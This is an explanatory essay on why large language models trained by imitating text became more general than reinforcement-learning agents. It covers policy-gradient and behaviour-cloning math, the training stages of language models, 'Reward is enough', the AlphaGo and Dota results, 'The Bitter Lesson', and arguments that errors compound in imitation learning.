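# Why the success of imitation learning in large language models surprised reinforcement learning researchers

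## Learning from examples and learning from reward

Large language models are neural networks that learn, in the first and largest stage of their training, to predict the next piece of text that a person wrote. They can answer questions, write software, translate and hold conversations, which is a wider range of tasks than any earlier AI system could handle. Many leading researchers of the 2010s had expected that breadth to come from agents that learn to achieve goals by trial and error, but models trained to imitate text became more general than those agents. The differences between the two kinds of training help explain why this was surprising and how surprising it should have been.

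### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Both kinds of training adjust a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability the policy gives action a in situation s.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on its own attempts and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced. Four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. The possible actions are pushing the cart left or right. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 for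 every moment the pole stays up. A rollout is one complete attempt, and in CartPole it ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off the track.

A value function estimates the total future reward the policy will earn from a given situation. A nearly upright pole and a pole already falling fast both earn a reward of 1 at that moment, but the upright one has the higher value. Nobody tells the system which push is right, so it needs exploration, or trying actions of unknown value to find ones that earn reward. If no attempt earns any reward, training has nothing to reinforce.

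In imitation learning, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it, the learner sees only an expert's demonstrations and has to come close to the expert's performance, as measured by a reward it never observes. The paper gives two reasons for learning this way. For many tasks, such as grasping an object with a robot hand, showing the behaviour is easier than writing down a reward for it. Imitation also removes the need for exploration, because the demonstrations already contain good actions.

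The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, tried it around 2009 on the racing game SuperTuxKart. His software recorded the screen and the buttons he pressed, and he trained a network to predict the buttons from the screen. The network could then drive the car by pressing the buttons it predicted.

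Behaviour cloning needs a measure of how good a prediction was. For language models, that measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.11 for 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01.

### Why next-token prediction is behaviour cloning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text can be treated as a set of demonstrations in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action the human author chose. A thousand-token web page then holds about a thousand demonstrated actions. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning with log loss then has exactly the same objective as standard language model training on raw text. Both pick the policy with the largest sum, over all texts and all positions, of log π(next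 token | text so far). Rohatgi, Block and colleagues also call next-token prediction a special case of behaviour cloning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025).

Text is unusual in two ways. First, each new situation is just the existing text with a token added, whereas a racing car moves according to the physics of the game. Second, the demonstrations come from many people. The "expert policy" in the mathematics can be any distribution over sequences of tokens, so for a web corpus it describes which tokens tend to follow which across everyone who wrote there, including people who were joking or wrong.

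### The two update rules

Training by either method comes down to small, repeated changes in the weights. The central quantity is ∇ log π(a | s), the gradient of the log-probability of an action, which is the direction in which to change the weights so that the action becomes more likely. The rules are:

- Imitation: change the weights along ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the demonstrator's action.
- Policy gradient: change the weights along Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s), where a is the model's own action and Ψ scores what followed.

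In the simplest case, Ψ is the total reward of the rollout. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

The imitation rule follows directly from log loss, since lowering −log π means raising log π. Deriving the policy gradient takes a few more steps, starting from the aim of maximising expected reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of each rollout's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of expected reward is the average over rollouts of the reward times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum of terms for the starting situation, the environment and the policy's choices, and the weights affect only the last of these. The gradient is therefore the average over rollouts of the reward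 times the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the actions taken. The system can estimate this average by making attempts and recording the rewards, without a formula for the environment. This estimate is the core of REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm.

These estimates are noisy, so researchers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. This reduces the variance of the update without changing its average. If the baseline is the value of the situation, the difference is the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average.

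Imitation can be viewed as nearly a kind of reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats it as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset in which every demonstrated action has an advantage of 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the gradients of both methods in a common notation. They differ in who produced the response and in whether a reward multiplies it. Suppose a model writes many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains by imitation on the rest. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that this update equals that of the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, up to a scaling factor.

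### One question, trained both ways

In *Lecture 5* of his course, Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all primes < 20?", with a reward of 1 if the answer is 77. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer is a single token and that a model gives probability 0.20 to "77", 0.60 to "78" (which counts 1 as a prime) and 0.20 to "58" (which leaves out 19). The log loss on the correct answer is −log 0.20, or 1.61.

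The network computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. If a training text contains "77", the gradient raises the score of "77" by 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and lowers the scores of the other two answers by their own probabilities, 0.60 and 0.20. One full step of that size takes "77" from 0.20 to 0.47, and the log loss falls to 0.75. Real training adjusts weights rather than scores and takes far smaller steps, but the directions are the same. Here is that step in four cases, with no baseline:

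| What happens | Weight on the update | Probability of "77" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: the text has "77" | 1 | 0.47 |
| Imitation: the text has "78" | 1 | 0.13 |
| RL: the model writes "77" (chance 0.20) | 1 | 0.47 |
| RL: the model writes "78" or "58" (chance 0.80) | 0 | 0.20 |

When the model writes "77", the RL update is identical to the imitation update, but four times in five it writes something else and learns nothing. Imitation learns from every example, including wrong ones. Training on a text that mistakenly counts 1 as a prime and gives "78" lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.13, whereas a checker would have given "78" no credit.

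A baseline lets the model learn a little from failures too. Before the model answers, the value of its situation is its chance of earning the reward, 0.20. With that as the baseline, a right answer gets a weight of 0.80 and a wrong one −0.20. Writing "78" now lowers the probability of "78" and raises that of the correct "77" from 0.200 to about 0.215. The probability of the incorrect "58" rises by exactly the same amount, because a reward of 0 doesn't indicate what the right answer would have been.

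The contrast is sharper if the model starts with a probability of only 0.001 on "77". A single demonstration gives a log loss of 6.91 and raises the score of the right answer by almost the full 1. With the policy gradient, the model needs a thousand attempts, on average, to get its first reward. This is the simplest form of the exploration problem, which is much milder for a model that has already learned from human text than for a network with random weights.

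The standard imitation rule also doesn't depend on how well the model is already doing. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises this rule for treating every demonstration as equally and maximally advantageous, and proposes using the model's current chance of success as a baseline. In the example, a demonstration of "77" would count for 0.80 at the start and for only 0.05 once the model's chance of success had reached 95 per cent.

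A real answer, such as a list of the primes followed by their sum, has many tokens. Imitation learning has a separate target for each one. If the model gives three successive tokens of a demonstration probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the whole string has probability 0.08, and its log loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61 = 2.53. RL on language models usually has one reward for the entire rollout. The simpler algorithms give every token in the rollout the same weight, so when an answer ends correctly, they reinforce any clumsy or mistaken steps along with the rest. Others train a second network as a value function and use it to give each token its own weight.

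### The stages of a current language model

The first stage, pretraining, trains a model to predict the next token in a broad corpus. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's textbook example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might add "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a quiz.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into one that replies to instructions. It keeps the same loss function but changes the data to examples of instructions with good responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them from people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models such as GPT-4o, which took the place of human demonstrators. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning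 Ability* (2026) classes SFT on a teacher model's text as a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

RL from human feedback (RLHF) is the next stage in the classic recipe. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people prefer. The language model then writes its own responses, and a policy-gradient method makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This stage is RL rather than imitation because the model trains on its own text, and human judgement enters through the reward.

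In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares a final answer with the known one or runs software tests on code the language model wrote. *RLSR* (2025) describes RLHF and RLVR as sharing one objective and differing only in where the reward comes from. In Tülu 3, RLVR was a small last step on about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to its R1 model in January 2025. Researchers still dispute what RLVR adds to a pretrained model.

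The stages no longer come in a fixed order. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on more than 100,000 worked solutions, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, mostly filtered from the RL-trained model's own output. The final stage was RL with both kinds of reward. Several 2026 models add on-policy distillation, in which developers train specialist teachers for fields such as mathematics and coding and then merge their skills into one student. Kimi K3 used nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. The student writes the text and is trained to match the teachers' probabilities at each token. According to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), the only difference from ordinary distillation is which model generates the training text. The student still imitates a teacher, but it trains on its own attempts, as in RL.

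Pretraining and SFT are both imitative stages under the definition of imitation as training on examples with no reward for outcomes. Understanding AI reports that machine-learning experts consider pretraining imitation learning because the model learns to reproduce what human authors did, but not everyone likes that term. Pretraining is also commonly called self-supervised learning. Lambert uses this name when he applies an image that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, presented in 2016, in which prediction is the cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. The name emphasizes learning the structure of the data. Some researchers go further and argue that predicting text well demands more than imitating its authors would. The identity that Foster and colleagues set out concerns the training objective and does not settle what a network has to learn to do well on it.

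## Why trial and error looked necessary for general intelligence

The RL-first view holds that trial and error driven by reward must be the main route to general intelligence. In the 2010s, its supporters could cite a mathematical definition of intelligence in terms of reward, and a series of programs that learned from reward and beat the best human players at difficult games. The results in the board game Go were particularly persuasive because researchers trained the same kind of network both on human moves and on the program's own games.

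### Intelligence as reward across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that built the Go programs and is now part of Google.

To make the definition mathematical, they needed a way to give any agent a goal. People can explain a goal in words, but Legg and Hutter thought that a high level of language was too much to assume of agents in general. They borrowed the method of animal trainers instead. The environment sends the agent rewards, and the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The formula is:

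Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent's policy, which can take into account everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward that the agent receives.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
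- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The set E is infinite, so its environments can't all have equal weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which builds in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate this by asking what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. An intelligent person answers 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial produces those four numbers and then 58.

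Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and a complicated game takes 100. An agent that earns half the available reward in the simple environment adds 0.5 × 2^(−5), or about 0.016, to its score. A specialist that plays the game perfectly adds 2^(−100), which is less than a billionth of a billionth of that. Legg and Hutter therefore rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

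Marcus Hutter had already worked out which agent would get the highest possible score, and he called it AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all computable environments, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for the history so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter proved that it converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would take far too much computation.

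The definition has the same difficulty. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) discusses a computable substitute that gives more weight to environments a program can compute quickly than to those with the shortest descriptions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard raises a deeper problem, which is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Hibbard proved that for any environment, someone could choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment, so a score that covers all environments is less neutral than it sounds.

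Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent's behaviour, however the agent came to behave that way, so a network that had learned from human text could in principle score well. AIXI also relies heavily on prediction, since it has to work out which environment it is in before it can choose an action. Legg and Hutter use reward to measure success, and the RL-first view needed a further argument that agents should also be trained with it.

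### The argument of "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, made that argument. All four were then at DeepMind. Silver had led the work on Go, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The paper came out a year after OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown how much a large language model could do, and it cited the GPT-3 paper.

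*Reward is enough* starts from the claim that reward can represent a wide variety of goals. Sutton had made a stronger claim in 2004, that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. Course slides from McGill University (2022) quote this as the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough* adds a claim about the abilities that pursuing such a goal would bring.

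The central example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve this one goal, and nobody has to specify them separately. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar set of abilities, including enough language to predict a mess from a conversation.

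"Reward Is Enough" argues that the choice of reward hardly matters for developing general intelligence, as long as the world is complicated enough. It gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect pebbles very well, the agent would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

"Reward is Enough" proposes building agents that learn by trial and error, which it describes as the most general and scalable way to maximise reward. A programmer can't foresee everything a long-lived agent will meet in a rich world, so the agent must keep adapting. The paper conjectures that a sufficiently powerful RL agent in a sufficiently rich environment would develop general intelligence.

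"Reward is Enough" also argues that the alternatives to reward maximisation fall short. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. Supervised learning from human data can't be enough for an intelligence that pursues non-human goals in non-human environments, and even where such data is plentiful, an imitator may be limited to behaviour that people already exhibit. By analogy, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the steps for building a nut-harvesting machine. The paper acknowledges that predicting a large corpus had brought significant success in language, but argues that this may not be sufficient, because speakers use language for a purpose, in a physical setting, and sometimes have to deal with events that no corpus covers.

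Replies published from 2021 to 2023 focused on different steps. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, disputed the first, the use of a single number as reward. Their journal response to the paper concerns rewards with several components, for agents with several objectives. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that the paper offered no specific evidence, only repeated assertions that known solutions were consistent with the thesis. Cotton (2023), in *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, questioned whether the idea was feasible, since the outcome seemed to presuppose very powerful RL agents.

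A system that maximises reward in a rich world would have to be intelligent, but a network that starts with random weights may have no practical way of becoming such a system. This feasibility objection is hard to answer, and Silver and colleagues concede much of it. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience their agents would need. They also allow that a good agent might use algorithms nobody has discovered, and that learning can fail in some artificial environments. Slides for a course at McGill University, where Precup teaches, present the paper as a thought experiment.

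The squirrel example also leaves out that a squirrel doesn't start from random weights. "Reward is Enough" discusses a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. It says that evolution provides such innate knowledge in animals and that design would provide it in artificial agents, though it sees limits to how much prior knowledge a designer could construct. Pretraining on human text later provided a great deal of it.

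The argument in "Reward is Enough" also applies to objectives other than reward. Any objective that is hard enough to satisfy will require many abilities, and accurately predicting everything people write is very hard. "Reward is Enough" responds that prediction doesn't choose actions. That is true of a system that predicts the weather, but a language model's predictions are also a policy, because it can write each token it predicts.

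### Go with and without human examples

Go was the best evidence that these possibilities were real. In 2015 most experts thought a program that could beat a professional on the full-sized board was at least a decade away. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), DeepMind first used behaviour cloning to train the original AlphaGo's 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then improved it with policy-gradient RL through self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. The improved network won about 80 per cent of its games against the version trained only by imitation.

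AlphaGo combined its policy network with a value network, which estimated who was winning, and with a search through possible continuations. The search worked better with moves suggested by the imitative network than with moves suggested by its RL-trained successor, even though the RL network was the stronger player. DeepMind attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL had concentrated on a single best one. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

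Human examples and self-play had both contributed to that result. In 2017 DeepMind removed the human examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and the rules of the game. Its single network had two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulations with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that follows possible lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones. In each simulation it favoured moves that had led to good positions and moves that the network rated highly but that it had seldom tried. It then evaluated the position it reached and updated the average value of each move that led there. Suppose the network initially gives move A a probability of 0.60 and move B 0.10, but the positions after B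 keep turning out better. The search might end with 400 visits to A, 1,100 to B and 100 to other moves. Early in the game the program would then play B with a probability of 1,100/1,600, or about 0.69.

Those visit shares become the training target. The network learns to give B a probability near 0.69 in that position and to predict the eventual winner. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The loss function, leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, is:

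loss = (z − v)² − Σ p_search(a) × log p_network(a), summed over the moves a

Here z is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. The second part is the log loss used in behaviour cloning. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by imitation, but it imitated a stronger player that the program built for itself by searching.

This allowed a fairly clean comparison. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games, using the same loss function with the human's move as the target, but gave the winner-prediction term much less weight to avoid overfitting and used a slightly different learning-rate schedule. The human-trained player was better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours.

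The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 54.3 per cent of positions, against 49.0 per cent for the self-play network after three days of training. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, according to the paper's table of errors. A network could thus copy professionals less accurately but judge their positions better and win more games.

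RL-first researchers had good reason to find this striking, because in Go the training signal that measured similarity to people led to weaker play than the other signal did. The paper warned that human data may limit how well systems that learn from it can perform. Singh, who wrote the accompanying commentary in *Nature*, concluded that RL systems can do much better than ones that rely on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

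AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The older version had trained for several months and used 48 of Google's specialised chips during play, while AlphaGo Zero used four. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached the highest rating in the table below. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games.

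| Program | Use of human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Initial training of the policy | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Initial training of the policy | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Starting point for self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

The 100–0 score overstates how much the human data had limited AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, and DeepMind measured the effect of design separately by training several networks on identical data. Switching to a residual network, whose layers have shortcuts between them, added over 600 Elo points, and combining AlphaGo's two networks into one added around another 600. The whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points. The test used smaller networks, so its results can't be subtracted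 directly from that gap, but much of the gain came from engineering unrelated to human examples.

AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master is more informative. Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human data had not prevented it from reaching superhuman play through self-play. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. This result favors learning from scratch, although the hand-designed features may account for part of the difference.

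The comparison has two further limits. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so it was copying players well below the best. The self-play network learned from much better targets, because each one came from 1,600 simulations with the exact rules of Go. Search also mattered during play. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 points, to slightly below that of the 2015 program. The experiment showed that reward and search can replace human examples when a computer can perfectly simulate the consequences of any move.

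AlphaZero followed in 2017 and applied almost the same algorithm to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It again started from random play, given only the rules, and defeated the leading program in each game. This was good evidence that the method was general, but the resulting players were still specialists because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

### StarCraft and Dota

In board games, players take turns and see the whole board. DeepMind and OpenAI next turned to video games in which players act continuously, see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins.

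DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and command armies. DeepMind first trained an agent to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. That agent ranked above 84 per cent of human players on the official ladder. RL then raised it above 99.8 per cent of them and into Grandmaster, the top league, after 44 days of training against a population of other agents. Some of these opponents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

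AlphaStar is evidence for RL, since the agent trained only by imitation stopped well short of the best players and the final agent, trained further with RL, surpassed it. But it is weak evidence for RL from scratch, because the final agent started from the imitative one and its training penalised it for moving too far from human play, much as RLHF penalises a language model for drifting from its starting point. When DeepMind left out the human data in a test, the agent did far worse. StarCraft has so many possible actions that random exploration seldom finds a sensible strategy.

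OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 without human examples. It controlled all five members of a team, in a game where each player makes around 20,000 decisions per match. After ten months of self-play, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

The Dota result was the strongest answer to people who thought that plain RL would fail on long tasks, but it took about 45,000 years of game time, by OpenAI's estimate. Engineers also helped the system by designing a reward with small bonuses for gold, kills and other signs of progress, because victory alone would have been too rare a signal. They scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters. Even so, by 2019 systems had surpassed the best human players in both Go and Dota without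 copying any of them.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the two camps that claim it

Sutton (2019) turned that direction into a general principle about AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. Building in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

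The examples in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" run from chess and Go to speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue won through massive search while most chess researchers were trying to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built around knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton ends the essay by calling for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

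RL-first researchers can read the essay as an argument for learning from experience. Human text is full of things that people have already discovered, and in Go, removing human examples produced a better player. But the essay fits language models just as well. They combine a simple objective and a general-purpose network with enormous computation, and nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about the world. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook describes finding the essay through articles that presented the language models GPT-4 and Grok 3 as new successes for its argument.

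The disagreement is about what counts as human knowledge. In Sutton's historical examples, the researchers whose methods lost had mostly written their own understanding into a program by hand. A model trained on text instead gets human knowledge as data for a general learning method. Sutton credits the later advances in speech recognition partly to "learning on huge training sets", and those sets were recordings of people. His examples therefore support the language-model reading more than his closing words do. Go is the exception, and the useful experience there came from a perfect simulator.

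Sutton has acknowledged the ambiguity. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models clearly exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

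Silver had drawn a different lesson from Go in 2017. He told the news agency AFP that AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms matter much more than big data or massive computation, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported. AlphaGo Zero needed far less hardware during play than its predecessor, but its training took about 1.6 trillion simulations (4.9 million games of roughly 200 moves each, with 1,600 simulations per move).

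### What the games left untested

Each of these systems mastered one game, and each game had features missing from most human activities, such as writing a good legal brief or planning a research project. A computer could run the game faster than real time and restart it at will. The rules determined who won. The system could also play against itself, which gave it an equally strong opponent at every stage, so even a beginner won about half its games and could learn from the results.

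By Legg and Hutter's standard, a perfect Go player has the same defect as Deep Blue, because it earns high reward in one complicated environment and very little elsewhere. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that their examples were far narrower than the environments animals face, and reasonably described them as practical evidence for the principle of reward maximisation. But no comparable success supported the theory's claim about breadth, that a rich enough environment would produce many abilities at once.

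In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It offered more than a thousand environments, including Atari games, browser games and simple web tasks. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent on many of them so that it could use what it had learned to pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly. This goal was close to a practical version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

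No such agent emerged. Universe ran ordinary programs in real time through a remote-desktop connection, so researchers couldn't speed them up as they could a purpose-built simulator, and delays between an action and its effect made learning harder. In 2018 OpenAI retired the platform in favour of Gym Retro, a collection of old console games that ran much faster in emulators. The project was short and its software was awkward, so its failure doesn't refute the RL-first view. But Andrej Karpathy, who worked on web-using agents at OpenAI in those years, later described a problem that better software wouldn't have fixed. An agent that starts by clicking and typing at random almost never completes a task on a web page, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. He thought the project had come far too early, before there were language models that could give an agent some idea of what was on the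 screen.

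## The prediction that an imitator's errors would accumulate

With human demonstrations, OpenAI's web agents would not have had to click at random, but RL researchers had a mathematical reason to doubt that imitation could get an agent through a long task. An imitator learns from situations the expert encountered. A small mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has little to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because these errors compound, the imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

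### How one mistake can spoil a whole task

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert encounters, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. The chance that it leaves the expert's path within T steps is then at most εT. Its training examples don't cover the situations that follow, so in the worst case it has a loss of 1 on every step, or T in total. The expected extra loss is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

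Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem. A program that sorts photographs with an error rate of ε makes about εT mistakes in T photographs, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the program makes about 0.1 mistakes, whereas the bound for behaviour cloning is 10. If T doubles, the program makes about twice as many mistakes, while the bound for behaviour cloning becomes four times as large.

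Some problems really do produce this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it always sees the correct previous item, and it errs with probability ε. When it has to rely on its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes is:

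T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times the number expected from the training error. It applies to a series of yes-or-no answers in which one error reverses every later answer until a second error reverses them back.

### DAgger and the driving game

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then performs the task while the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation that comes up. The learner retrains on the earlier examples and these corrections together, and the process repeats.

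Suppose the learner acts for a while and the expert then finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if it picks a different action from the expert, which happens with probability ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each of the T steps then adds at most uε on average, so the expected total extra cost is at most uεT.

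If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is 1 and the cost in the earlier example is 0.1 instead of 10. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is still small and the cost grows in proportion to T. But if even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. ε may also be higher than in behaviour cloning, because it now measures the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to.

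Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The learner, which was simpler than a neural network, set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. With behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off, and extra demonstration laps didn't help because the expert's laps were much alike and seldom showed a recovery. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

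In Super Mario Bros., behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its examples never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger collected the missing examples by putting Mario in that position during training.

The gap was much smaller in a test on handwriting, where the system read words letter by letter and used its guess at each letter to help with the next. It got 82 per cent of letters right when it read each one separately, 83.6 per cent when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. An early mistake had a limited effect because the system also had an image of every letter. A language model writing a long answer has no similar source of new information, and more and more of its input is text it wrote itself.

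DAgger needs an expert available during training, so it also looks impractical for language models if the expert has to be human. Understanding AI argues that there aren't enough people to correct every mistake a language model could make. But the expert can be another model, as in on-policy distillation, which is essentially DAgger.

### LeCun's formula for language models

Yann LeCun made a simpler argument about autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time from the tokens before it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces its most-cited version to a paper that LeCun wrote in 2022. If each token has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)^n. This falls quickly as n grows:

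| Error rate per token | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

In a thread reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun accepted that training can reduce ε but argued that it can't eliminate the problem, and that a real solution would have to stop generating text autoregressively. He still held this view in September 2025, when he told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

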